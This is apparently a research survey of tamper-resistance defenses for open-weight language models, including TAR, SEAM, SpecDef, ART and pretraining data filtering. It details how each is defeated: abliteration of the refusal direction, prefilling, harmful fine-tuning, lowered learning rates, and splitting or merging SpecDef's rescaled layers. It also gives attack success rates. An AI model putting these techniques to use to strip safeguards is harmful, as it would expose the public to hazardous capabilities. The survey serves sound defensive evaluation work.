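Zloczower and colleagues follow the advice of Carlini and colleagues about attack iterations and report what they call a cost curve, which plots harmfulness and general ability against the amount of training. A reader can pick any level of harmfulness and compare the curves with and without the defense to see how many times more training the defended model needs to reach it. On a logarithmic training axis, equal ratios are equal horizontal distances, so a defense that triples the training needed at every level of harmfulness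 shifts the whole curve to the right by the same distance.

The early part of such a curve can make a defense look slower to break than it is. In these runs, the learning rate rose for the first 337 steps and then fell gradually until step 3,375, so the model saved at step 225 had not yet been trained at the full rate. An attacker limited to 225 steps would use a faster schedule and probably get further.

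Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, condense the curve into one number. They point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. Their measure, the tamper resistance integral (TRI), adds up the product of safety and capability over an attack of $T$ steps:

$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t) \cdot \text{Capability}(t) \, dt$$

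Safety is the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying them at each step prevents a model from earning a high score by being safe at one step and capable at another. The published values are all below 1, so they must be averages over the run rather than totals.

In tests of eleven models, TAR scored lowest, at 0.145, because it had lost so much general ability. Its average safety of 0.917 means it answered only about 8% of the biology questions correctly, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It was probably failing to give a recognizable answer, which the formula counts as safety. The capability factor corrects for this, which is an advantage over measuring safety alone.

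The score is a weaker measure of resistance. A Llama-3.1 model with no added defense scored 0.316, and a Llama-3 model defended with latent adversarial training scored 0.321. A model that scored 60% on WMDP-Bio and 79% on the general tests throughout would get 0.40 × 0.79, or about 0.32, without resisting anything. The 0.005 gap between the two Llama models is also too small to interpret, since changing the batch size from 8 to 4 moved the undefended model's score by 0.022.

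Dahlgren and Muhamed fix the attack at 500 steps and test the model every 100. In the sweep by Rosati and colleagues, most successful attacks took fewer than 100 steps, so a failure that early would occur between the first two measurements. The choice of 500 steps also matters because a longer attack can reverse the ranking of two defenses.

Two hypothetical defenses, P and Q, both keep their models' capability at 0.8 throughout. Under P, the model scores 25% on WMDP-Bio, the same as guessing, for 600 steps, then the defense suddenly fails and the score jumps to 70%. Under Q, the score rises to 45% right away but never goes higher. P's product is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 before the failure and 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24 after it. Q's is always 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44.

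| | Average over 500 steps | Average over 3,000 steps | WMDP-Bio at step 500 | WMDP-Bio at step 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | 0.31 | 25% | 70% |
| Q | 0.44 | 0.44 | 45% | 45% |

P's average over 3,000 steps is (600 × 0.60 + 2,400 × 0.24) / 3,000 = 0.312. The two defenses tie at 1,080 steps, with P scoring higher in any shorter test and Q in any longer one. P would be the better choice against someone who gives up after an hour of training, and Q against someone who can leave a computer running for a week. A single number computed at 500 steps favors P and doesn't show that Q does better in longer tests.

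Something similar may be happening in the gradient-sealing results. In the test with fictitious authors, Li and colleagues measured how much of each answer an attacker could recover from the model, and compared their method with an older one, NPO+SAM:

| | At release | After 5 passes | After 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sealing | 3.38% | 4.71% | 5.38% |
| NPO+SAM | 4.73% | 5.10% | 5.53% |

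Gradient sealing is ahead at every point, but its lead shrinks from 1.35 percentage points to 0.16. If both scores kept rising at their rates over the last five passes, they would cross after about three more. Li and colleagues note the narrowing and don't claim that their model learns more slowly. The attack ended too early to show whether the ranking would change.

Hitting times don't depend on the length of the test in this way. If a model first scores 60% at step 650, the hitting time is still 650 when the attack runs to step 10,000. A run that never reaches the threshold gives only a minimum, such as "more than 3,375 steps".

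## Attacks that involve no fine-tuning: a dispute over kind, not amount

All the attacks on RepNoise, TAR and the six defenses tested by Zloczower and colleagues involved training the model further, and the arguments were mostly about how much training an attacker may do and with which settings. But someone who only wants a model to stop refusing may not need to train it. Refusal training leaves the withheld knowledge in the model, and an attacker can extract it with less effort than fine-tuning takes.

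One way to attack a model without fine-tuning is abliteration, which suppresses the model's internal signal for refusal. Andy Arditi and coauthors reported in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single pattern in their activations. An attacker who has the weights can cancel this pattern, either while the model runs or by permanently editing the weights. The other way is prefilling, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. A chat model writes one token at a time, each depending on the text so far, and it typically refuses in its first few words. If the attacker has already written a cooperative opening, the model may continue from there.

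TAR and SEAM work by controlling what happens when someone trains the model, but neither attack involves training. A defender can therefore exclude these attacks only by limiting the kind of attack, not the number of fine-tuning steps. A long hitting time for fine-tuning also doesn't measure resistance to them, because they are outside the family of attacks it covers.

### SEAM and its appendix

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposed SEAM, the defense meant to make harmful training destroy a model's ordinary abilities. Its threat model is an attacker who has the weights and fine-tunes them on harmful questions and answers.

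In tests by Wang and colleagues, SEAM did well against that attacker, creating what they call a "no-win situation for adversaries". They attacked Llama-2-7B-chat with 250 training steps and repeated each attack with 20 random seeds. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the average harmfulness score, out of 100, was 77.5 for the undefended model and 3.1 for the defended one. At 2 × 10⁻⁴, the defended model scored 0 for harmfulness, but its average on general tests fell to 26.6%, about half its original level. After strong attacks, its answers were often strings of disconnected words.

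The defenders count a model as compromised if it scores above 10 for harmfulness while keeping more than 30% on the general tests. None of the eleven attacks they plotted for Llama-2 met this definition, but two of their results on newer models did, from attacks within the defense's stated limits. Llama-3.1-8B reached 12.6 for harmfulness with 35.5% on the general tests, and Llama-3.2-3B reached 17.5 with 40.4%. Both harmfulness scores are far below the undefended scores of about 78.

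In an appendix, Wang and colleagues also report suppressing the refusal signal. The attack worked 99% of the time on the undefended model and 98% on the SEAM model. They then fine-tuned the SEAM model on 500 examples of more varied refusals, meant to make the signal harder to isolate, and the attack's success rate fell to 36%.

This attack is outside the defense's stated limits, since the threat model covers only fine-tuning. The paper's abstract is also mainly about harmful fine-tuning, so a careful reader might take "adversaries" to mean people who fine-tune. But someone deciding whether to release a model could easily miss that restriction.

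### What the May 2026 tests found

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kevin Kuo, Virginia Smith and Chhavi Yadav tested both attacks on TAR and SEAM more thoroughly. They write that nobody had evaluated the attacks against these defenses before, but Wang's appendix had. They trained the two defenses into models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, gave the models harmful prompts from three collections, and had another language model judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a harmful answer.

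| Prompts | Safeguard | No attack | Prefilling | Suppression | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | none added | 13 | 20 | 85 | 86 |
| | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | none added | 5 | 10 | 97 | 99 |
| | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | none added | 7 | 11 | 97 | 98 |
| | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

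Suppression worked almost as well on SEAM as on the ordinary model. It also left SEAM usable, since its score on a general-knowledge exam fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%. Suppression didn't trigger SEAM's trap because it involves no training.

Prefilling alone had little effect on the 8B models, though Kuo and his coauthors used one generic opening and did not try to improve it. It had more effect on some smaller models. For SEAM on a 3B Llama model, prefilling worked on 20% of the BeaverTails prompts, suppression on 41% and the two together on 80%.

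The suppression figures come from a search over attack variants, which may inflate them. For the 8B model, the researchers tried 96 variants and counted a prompt as a success if any variant worked. The judge therefore had up to 96 chances per prompt to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, and these errors were independent, it would flag at least one answer for 1 − 0.99⁹⁶, or about 62%, of the prompts even if every answer were harmless. Real errors probably cluster on the same prompts, so the effect should be smaller, but it could still be substantial.

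Kuo and colleagues checked how much of the success depends on the full search. They report that 20 random variants achieved 60% of the full success rate on average, though in an appendix they give 66% for the 8B models and 64% for the 1B models. The appendix results for the 3B models work out to an average of about 43%.

An attacker can also test the variants on practice prompts and keep the most successful one. On SEAM, a single variant chosen this way worked on 58% of the BeaverTails prompts and 84% of AdvBench, but only 8% of HarmBench, where it took five variants to reach 90%. SEAM's weakness is therefore real and not a product of repeated tries. On TAR, by contrast, one chosen variant worked on 6% of the BeaverTails prompts, compared with 5% without any attack.

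It's hard to tell how well TAR resists suppression. The full search succeeds on 33% of the HarmBench prompts in the main results but on 77% in the test of search effort, although the paper describes the same search in both cases. In a later experiment with a different judge, suppression worked on TAR for 83% of BeaverTails prompts, compared with 26% earlier. On a small Gemma model, suppression worked 76% of the time even with the original judge.

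TAR had again damaged the model, whose general-knowledge score was 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model, so some of its apparent resistance may be an inability to write useful answers. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own TAR models instead of using the released ones, simulating attacks of 4 to 16 steps rather than 64, and they trained SEAM on different data from Wang's. They tested only the form of TAR that protects refusals, so the results don't show whether either attack can recover the biology knowledge that the main form is supposed to remove.

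*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, extends the question to another kind of safeguard. It tested attacks on Qwen3.5-9B, a 1B Llama model with a self-destructive defense, and SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers made safety part of the initial training. One family of attacks combined malicious instructions with prefilling, and the other suppressed refusal. The attacks made harmful answers substantially more common, and the paper recommends that developers test prompts, activations and weights before a release. Both the conclusion and the advice are close to Kuo's.

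### Training against suppression

Kuo and colleagues also propose a remedy, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which works like TAR but simulates a different attacker. During training, ART suppresses the refusal signal, measures how well the resulting model predicts harmful text, and adjusts the original weights to make that prediction worse. A second loss is meant to preserve ordinary behavior.

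A developer can use ART alone or add it to another defense. The next table gives success rates on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as scored by the different judge. The fine-tuning attack made 20 passes through 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful.

| Safeguard | Fine-tuning | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM + ART | 73.6% | 78% |
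| TAR + ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART reduced the success of suppression by 34 percentage points but gave no protection against fine-tuning. Each defense mostly helps against the kind of attack it simulates, as one would expect if resistance to one kind is little evidence of resistance to the other. TAR and ART together protected against fine-tuning better than either alone, but suppression still worked two times in three.

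SEAM was built to resist fine-tuning attacks but hardly reduced their success here. In Wang's own test with 10% harmful data, it had lowered the harmfulness score from 50.9 to 9.1. The two tests differed in base model, SEAM training data and attack length, so this is more a failure to generalize than a refutation of the original result.

On a 1B Gemma model with no other defense, ART lowered the success rate of suppression from 93% to 49%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 0% to 11%. Kuo and colleagues tested ART against the same kind of suppression it simulates, so an attacker who varies the method might do better, as happened with TAR.

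### Is it fair to exclude a cheaper attack?

Kuo and colleagues argue that both attacks "lie within the open-weight threat model" that these defenses target, but they later write that the defenses' threat model assumes an attacker has to introduce harmful capabilities by fine-tuning. The two statements are compatible only if "threat model" has two meanings. An attacker who downloads a model can carry out both attacks, but whether the creators of a particular defense claimed it would stop them depends on what they wrote.

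Tamirisa and colleagues restrict TAR's threat model to fine-tuning attackers and explicitly exclude jailbreaks, although they score its refusals by how often jailbreak prompts work. That exclusion covers prefilling. Suppression is less clear-cut because they also define tampering as any attack that directly modifies the weights, and suppression can be done with a permanent weight edit. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) also count changes to activations as tampering, so their definition covers suppression by either method.

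Suppose everyone accepts the exclusion. The TAR and SEAM papers' claims about fine-tuning then stand or fall on the fine-tuning results alone, and it would be wrong to call either defense refuted because suppression works. That still leaves the question of how much the defense is worth. An attacker who doesn't care about the method will use the cheapest one that works:

$$\text{cost of a break} = \min(c_{\text{fine-tuning}},\; c_{\text{suppression}},\; c_{\text{prefilling}},\; \ldots)$$

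Suppose, using invented prices, that fine-tuning away the refusals costs $5 on an ordinary model and $500 on a defended one, while suppressing them costs $1 on either. The defense makes fine-tuning a hundred times more expensive, but the cheapest attack still costs $1. Neither Kuo's paper nor Wang's compares what the attacks cost in practice, though *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026), which appears to be a workshop version of Kuo's paper, describes both attacks as needing minimal compute.

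Excluding an attack that takes fewer resources seems fair when defining a research problem, but not when making a claim about security.

Defenders can reasonably reply that a safeguard can be one layer among several. The TAR paper suggests combining it with protection against jailbreaks in future work, and Wang's 500 extra refusals are a small example of a second layer. If each research team had to stop every attack at once, nobody could publish partial progress. But the reply works only if someone adds the other layers, and by the equation above, a layer helps only when it makes the easiest attack harder, which is a reason to work on suppression and prefilling first. The combinations so far are weak, and nobody has shown that a model with more layers would still be useful.

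The exclusion is also easier to defend when a safeguard removes knowledge. If a model has lost its knowledge of virology, making it cooperative won't bring that knowledge back, so an attacker has to retrain it. But it is hard to establish that the knowledge is gone. Changing the question format was enough to recover some biology knowledge from the first TAR model, so even this kind of defense needs to be tested against attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

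### TamperBench: a common list of attacks

Readers can't compare results if each defense paper sets its own exclusions. *TamperBench*, which Saad Hossain, Tom Tseng and their coauthors released in 2026, tries to set a common scope by testing every defense against the same nine attacks. The attacker can tune their settings.

The benchmark scores harm from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. The capability condition allows a loss of at most 10% on a general exam, so that the search doesn't pick models whose general capability has been ruined. Without this limit, one attack on Qwen3-8B cut the exam score from 59% to 18% while making the model look very harmful.

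All 21 models failed, with at least one attack on each reaching a harm score above 0.74 while meeting the capability condition. The most effective attack on 14 of them was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model to respond to a jailbreak prompt. Its harm score averaged 0.84, only slightly higher than the 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning. In a smaller trial, larger models did no better, and harmful LoRA training raised a 70B Llama model's harm score to 0.93.

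Five of the 21 models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the exam score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. The capability condition doesn't account for this drop, because it compares the attacked model with the defended one. An attacked TAR model can therefore pass with an exam score of about 16%, even though an attacker could download the undefended model and start from about 45%.

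Hossain and his coauthors also trained seven defenses into three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Because several of the defenses had been designed for weaker attackers, they then tried a much weaker fine-tuning attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After they also tuned the defenses' settings, Booster lowered the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, the score reached at least 0.82 with every defense in this comparison. Testing only the strong attack would have missed Booster's success against the weak one.

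Eight of the benchmark's nine attacks are forms of fine-tuning, so it barely tests the attacks in this dispute. The ninth manipulates the model's internal representations as it runs, and it raised harm only mildly in the 7B and 8B models. The benchmark includes neither suppression of the refusal signal nor prefilling, although one of the five defended models, ReFAT, was trained against simulated suppression. Kuo and colleagues found that suppression worked on 85% to 97% of prompts for an ordinary 8B model, so the benchmark's results alone could mislead a reader into thinking that attacks without training are a minor threat.

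*TamperBench* also tests only whether models refuse, not whether they lack hazardous knowledge. Nearly all its models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Its main scores leave out the compute each attack used, so a defense may get no credit for delaying an attacker for a long time.

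## SpecDef: a defense published with the cost of undoing it

Rosati and colleagues introduced SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, in the February 2026 paper in which they also re-tested RepNoise and nine other methods. Outsiders had to work out how to defeat most of the defenses described so far, but Rosati and colleagues did that work for SpecDef themselves. In the abstract, they claim that SpecDef slows fine-tuning in "non-adversarial settings" and that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo it by enlarging the model, at a cost that grows linearly.

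Some of the same researchers had sounded more hopeful in 2025. In *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues presented the technique as a "lock" that stops people from training a released model on any task. Their later paper kept the defense but also proved that there is a way to undo it.

### Why sharp curvature slows training

As a simple example, suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is ½cw², which is lowest at w = 0. Here c is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes as w moves. The slope at w is cw, so a training step with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηc)w. A learning rate of 1/c reaches the minimum in one step. Between 1/c and 2/c, each step overshoots the minimum but still ends up closer to it. Above 2/c, each step lands farther away than the last, and training diverges.

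One sharply curved direction slows training in all the others, because every weight is trained at the same learning rate. If c is 10, a safe rate is 0.1, and a second weight with a curvature of 1 gets halfway to its best value in about seven steps. If c is a million, the rate has to fall to 0.000001, and getting halfway takes about 693,000 steps.

For a general loss, let L be a limit on the curvature in any direction, θ₀ the starting weights and θ* the weights where training would come to rest. Gradient descent at a rate of 1/L will find a point where the slope is at most ε within this many steps:

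$$k = \frac{(L \,\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|)^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

The formula multiplies the curvature L by the distance to travel, divides by the slope you will accept, and squares the result, so doubling L quadruples the number of steps. For a bowl-shaped loss and the best method of this type, the number grows only with the square root of L.

Both results give a number of steps that is always enough for training to finish, but training can finish well before then. A defender would rather have a lower bound on the hitting time, which would guarantee a minimum number of steps. The results therefore explain why SpecDef might work, but they don't prove that an attacker needs any particular number of steps.

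A defender could also try to raise k by increasing the distance. Rosati and colleagues rejected this because a pretrained model already lies close to good weights for most tasks, and earlier attempts to push models away had failed. They raised the curvature instead. Many language models learn nothing at a learning rate below about 10⁻⁶ because the updates are too small. If the curvature is so sharp that training diverges at any rate above that, no usable rate is left.

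### Rescaling a model without changing its answers

Suppose one layer of a network multiplies its input by 3. Two layers, the first multiplying by 3,000,000 and the second by 0.000001, can replace it without changing the output for any input. If a training step adds 0.00001 to the original layer's weight, 3 becomes 3.00001. If it adds the same amount to the second new layer's weight, 0.000001 becomes 0.000011, and the two layers together now multiply by 33.

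Real layers multiply their input by matrices, which stretch it by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are the matrix's singular values. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the model's sharpest curvature that grows with the largest singular value of a weight matrix, if the neighboring layers line up with the stretched direction. In a tiny three-layer network, increasing the largest singular value from 10 to 1,000 raised the sharpest curvature from about 8 to about 580 on average.

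SpecDef starts by writing a weight matrix as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V only rotate or reflect. It multiplies the largest singular values by a number α to get a new list, Σ̃, and inserts a compensating layer:

$$\theta = \underbrace{U\Sigma\tilde{\Sigma}^{-1}U^\top}_{\text{compensating layer}} \; \underbrace{U\tilde{\Sigma}V^\top}_{\text{stretched layer}}$$

The neighboring Uᵀ and U cancel, then Σ̃⁻¹ and Σ̃, which leaves the original matrix. In most of their language-model tests, Rosati and colleagues stretched 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. The procedure runs once, before release. It took under 15 seconds for ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model. Even with α at a billion, scores on general tests moved by no more than one point. Treating every layer can double the model's size, though.

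### What the multiplier does to an attack

They tested SpecDef on 8-billion-parameter Llama models with the two attacks from their sweep of earlier defenses, relearning biology and fine-tuning on BeaverTails. As before, a run ended at 60% on the attacker's test or when perplexity doubled, which they call divergence. These are the averages over three runs at the lowest learning rate, 10⁻⁶:

| Multiplier α | Relearning biology | Harmful fine-tuning |
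|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defense) | succeeded, 120 steps | succeeded, 293 steps |
| 1,000 | some runs diverged, 176 steps | some runs diverged, 33 steps |
| 10,000 | all diverged, 13 steps | some runs diverged, 13 steps |
| 1,000,000 | all diverged, 10 steps | all diverged, 10 steps |

With a multiplier of 10,000, every biology run diverged at all five learning rates. Making the BeaverTails attack diverge required a multiplier of a million. The low step counts in the bottom row favor the defender because they measure how soon the attacker's model broke. In some of the image-generator tests, the attacked model produced only black pictures.

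A multiplier that is too small can help the attacker, because larger gradients speed up training until they are large enough to make it diverge. The clearest case was SpecDef added to RepNoise. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, RepNoise alone held for all 2,597 steps of the BeaverTails attack. With SpecDef added at a multiplier of 1,000, the attack succeeded in about 40 steps and no run diverged. Rosati and colleagues write that they intend SpecDef only for high multipliers, but the result shows that combining two weak defenses can leave a model easier to attack than using one alone.

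Someone whose training diverges will normally lower the learning rate and try again. The main language tests didn't go below a rate of 10⁻⁶ because ordinary models didn't learn at lower rates. A rescaled model reacts much more strongly to a small change in its weights, so a lower rate might be enough to train it.

An experiment on an image generator suggests that lowering the learning rate can overcome SpecDef. With a multiplier of 10,000 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, SpecDef hindered the model from relearning Van Gogh's style. At 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷, the attacked model's pictures were about as close to that style as an undefended model's. (This assumes that the researchers trained the undefended model at 10⁻⁴ for every comparison, as their results for another defense suggest.) A multiplier of a million still gave protection at 10⁻⁷, the lowest rate tested. Lowering the learning rate takes no expertise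 or bad intent, so this weakness would matter even in the non-adversarial settings SpecDef is meant for.

An attacker can also switch to an optimizer that adapts its steps to the shape of the loss. Rosati and colleagues tried three. Every run diverged at a multiplier of 1,000 with Sophia and 10,000 with AdaHessian, but Muon's runs did not all diverge until 100,000. At 1,000, Muon's fastest setting succeeded in 140 steps on average, compared with 316 without the defense, though the runs varied widely.

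They explain the failures with a small network whose curvature they could compute exactly. SpecDef had put most of the sharp curvature into interactions between weights in different layers, which optimizers miss if they estimate curvature one weight at a time. Rosati and colleagues claim in the abstract that SpecDef "provably" slows this class of optimizers too, but in an appendix they call that guarantee "permissive". Stretching the weights allows the relevant quantity to grow but doesn't force it to.

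### Splitting the layers

Attackers can also use rescaling. If a defender can stretch a matrix and compensate in a new layer, an attacker can spread the stretching over several new layers so that none of them is stretched to an extreme.

The paper's Theorem 8 gives the number of layers this takes. Take a feed-forward network with n weight matrices, and let M be the largest singular value among them. To bring every singular value down to at most

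$$M^{1/k}$$

the attacker needs to add no more than (k − 1)n linear layers. Suppose the largest singular value is 10⁶ and the attacker splits each layer into three. The cube root of 10⁶ is 10², so each of the three layers stretches by 100, and 100 × 100 × 100 gives back the original million. A singular value of 8 in the same matrix becomes 2 in each layer. A network with 30 matrices ends up with 90, and its outputs stay the same.

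The theorem is about singular values and doesn't establish when training will work again. To find out, Rosati and colleagues stretched one layer of an unlearned Llama-3.1-8B and ran the biology attack at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows the number of steps needed to reach 60%.

| Layers added | α = 10⁵ | α = 10⁶ | α = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | diverged | diverged | diverged |
| 1 | 130 | diverged | diverged |
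| 2 | 80 | 100 | diverged |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Without the defense, the attack took 30 to 80 steps. Training works when a multiplier of 10⁵ is split in two, which leaves about 316 per layer. It diverges when 10⁶ is split in two or 10⁹ in three, both of which leave 1,000 per layer. For this model and learning rate, the attacker has to get the per-layer multiplier below some value between 316 and 1,000.

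Undoing the defense takes more resources when it covers the whole model, because the effects of moderate stretching in many layers multiply. Rosati and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small chat model that normally stops refusing harmful requests within ten fine-tuning steps. Applying SpecDef to every layer increased the model from 360 million to 876 million parameters. To train it again, the attacker needed about 4 times that many parameters for a multiplier of 100,000, 6 times for a million and 10 times for ten million.

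In the last case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 GB and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. If the attack still takes ten steps, it now lasts 75 seconds instead of 27. The parameter count rose from 876 million to 4.99 billion, a factor of 5.7 rather than ten. The tenfold figure probably leaves out parts of the model that the attacker doesn't split. At two bytes each, the enlarged model's parameters take up about 9.3 GB, so the memory figures seem to cover only the stored weights and not the additional memory that training needs.

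### Why a linear cost is a weak barrier

With a good encryption scheme, each bit added to the key doubles the work of guessing it, so a defender can easily make an attack infeasible for anyone. A defender gains much less by strengthening SpecDef. Squaring its multiplier, from 10⁶ to 10¹², forces an attacker to split each layer into six instead of three, which only doubles the size of the attacker's model.

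The attacks also need little compute to begin with. Ten times the 34 processor-hours that O'Brien and colleagues spent on their biology attack would be 340, which an individual could still rent. The extra memory would be a bigger obstacle for a very large model, since ten times 70 billion parameters no longer fits on one server. Rosati and colleagues conclude that even a substantial training budget deters only attackers with few skills and resources, and wouldn't stop a state that wants to develop weapons.

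An attacker can probably avoid even the linear increase in work. SpecDef puts nothing between the stretched layer and the layer that compensates for it, so anyone who notices can multiply the two matrices together and recover the original, apart from rounding errors. The model then shrinks back to its old size and should train as easily as it did before the defense.

Rosati and colleagues say only once that SpecDef "is not secure" because an adversary may combine the layers. They did not try to hide the layers, since the splitting attack would work anyway, and they report no test of combining them. Elsewhere they call attacks cheaper than splitting unlikely, which is hard to reconcile with that remark. The fourfold to tenfold costs seem to apply to a version of SpecDef with better-hidden layers, which nobody has built.

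### Two regimes

Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, which has no adversaries, from a security regime, which has motivated attackers of varying skill and budget. They recommend methods like SpecDef only for the safety regime.

SpecDef's threat model excludes attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch and those who distill the released model by training another to imitate its outputs. The first exclusion makes sense, as it did for TAR. The second is more convenient for the defender, because SpecDef leaves the model's outputs unchanged and so does nothing to hinder distillation. For the same reason, it should give no protection against prefilling or suppression of the refusal signal.

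SpecDef blocks all training, which creates a separate problem in the safety regime. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer-service transcripts can accidentally remove the model's refusals, and SpecDef would stop this only by blocking fine-tuning on those transcripts altogether. An engineer who looked into the problem would find the extra layers, merge them and continue fine-tuning, leaving the refusals as fragile as before. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and hope that later methods can block training only on chosen kinds of data.

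One response is to rely partly on the law. In the 2025 paper, Rosati and colleagues compared the lock to digital rights management, the copy protection on films and games, which is backed by laws against circumventing it. Those laws apply even when the protection is weak. A similar rule might keep a company from merging the layers, but it would do little to deter someone already planning a serious crime.

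Another response is a secret key. In *Secret Coordinates*, a student project at MIT, Choi studies rescalings that leave the model's function unchanged but make editing easier for people who hold the key than for everyone else. Choi proves that key holders have this advantage for one simple kind of edit in a two-layer linear model. A key might keep honest users from being locked out, but it wouldn't obviously stop the splitting attack, which an attacker can compute from the public weights alone.

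### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 8 is about one way of slowing an attacker. To extend it, Rosati and colleagues prove in Theorem 7 that any change that can raise a model's sharpest curvature without limit, while keeping its outputs essentially the same, has to work through the weight matrices. They assume that the inputs are bounded and that the fixed functions between the layers don't amplify differences much, which they argue is roughly true of modern language models. Together, the theorems mean the splitting attack can undo every defense of this type.

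The SpecDef paper sometimes claims more than its theorems support. Its main text states that any method that maximizes the training time for unsafe goals is open to the attack. But an appendix on earlier defenses such as RepNoise and TAR states that the framework "does not rule out these resistance methods as a class". The appendix is right, because the theorems cover only changes that preserve the model's function, while unlearning changes what the model computes. The theorems also concern slowing without any upper limit, whereas a defender might be satisfied with a thousandfold delay.

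The earlier defenses don't seem to use sharp curvature. Rosati and colleagues found no singular value above about 15 in the defended models, much as in the original model, so an attacker would have no large singular value to split. They suspect that these methods make the loss unusually flat for harmful data, which leaves the attacker with tiny gradients. If so, an attacker should sharpen the curvature slightly.

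They tested this by applying SpecDef to 20 layers of each model, with a multiplier of only 10. Models defended with RepNoise and RMU had resisted the attack for 510 steps, but now reached 60% on the biology test in 26 and 23 steps. The same rescaling sped up the attack on an undefended model from 100 steps to 20, so the ratio of defended to undefended steps fell from more than 5 to between 1.1 and 1.3. A model defended with GradDiff, another unlearning method, still took about ten times as many steps as the undefended model, but that was only 196. TAR did somewhat better, averaging 51% when its runs ended, and at least one of those runs diverged.

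These results are bad for the defenses, but they come from experiments on particular models, and a new method could do better without contradicting either theorem. The step bound also allows for a defense that increases the distance an attacker has to cover. Rosati and colleagues dismissed that option because pretrained models start close to what the attacker wants, but that is less obviously true of a model that was never trained on the hazardous text.

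## Deep Ignorance: filtered training data and a cheap change of coordinates

The language-model defenses described so far start with a model trained on the hazardous text. In *Deep Ignorance*, published in August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues removed that text before training. They reasoned that fine-tuning quickly revives knowledge a model already has, but that teaching it something new should take much longer. Their filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the other defenses in their tests. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues argued that this result comes from how the models' weights happen to be scaled, not from their missing knowledge.

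### Filtering 400 million documents

The filter uses a list of 6,178 technical terms that a large language model extracted from papers on hazardous biology. It flags every training document that contains at least two of these terms, about 8% of the total. The strong version discards every flagged document. The weak version does the same for the first 500 billion tokens of training, but for the last 50 billion it runs flagged documents through a small classifier and keeps those classified as harmless. Even using the classifier throughout added less than 1% to the computing needed to train a model.

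O'Brien's team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on the full data and the others on filtered data. The models are otherwise identical, so the comparison isolates the effect of the filter. These are their scores before any attack:

| Training data | WMDP-Bio, robust subset | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
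| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The robust subset leaves out the easily guessed questions. In the version with hidden options, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Filtering the training data lowered its score on this version to chance, with little loss of general knowledge.

The unfiltered model didn't have much hazardous knowledge to remove. It scored only 43% on the robust subset, compared with 65% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, because the team had stopped training early to save money for filtering experiments. The dispute is therefore about a gap of roughly ten points in a fairly weak model.

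### How long the protection lasted

The abstract's claim of "substantial resistance" rests on the attack of 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. This attack trained the model twice on the WMDP-Bio creators' collection of papers, from which they had drawn the test questions. In a blog post, O'Brien and colleagues call the filter tamper-resistant if the filtered model still scores below the unfiltered one after an attack. The filtered model's scores rose during this attack but stayed below the unfiltered model's throughout.

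The filtered models also passed a test that RepNoise and TAR had failed. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text left their biology scores unchanged. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

A University of Oxford press release went well beyond these results. It quotes Stephen Casper, one of the paper's two lead authors, as saying the model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The model did acquire some of the knowledge during the attack, but not enough to catch up.

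The paper itself is more careful, acknowledging that 10,000 steps isn't very much, since anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more. O'Brien and colleagues hope a shortage of data will hinder attackers more. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, so they think good attack data might cost tens of thousands of dollars. However, their published curves average all four runs of the attack, while an attacker would keep the best one.

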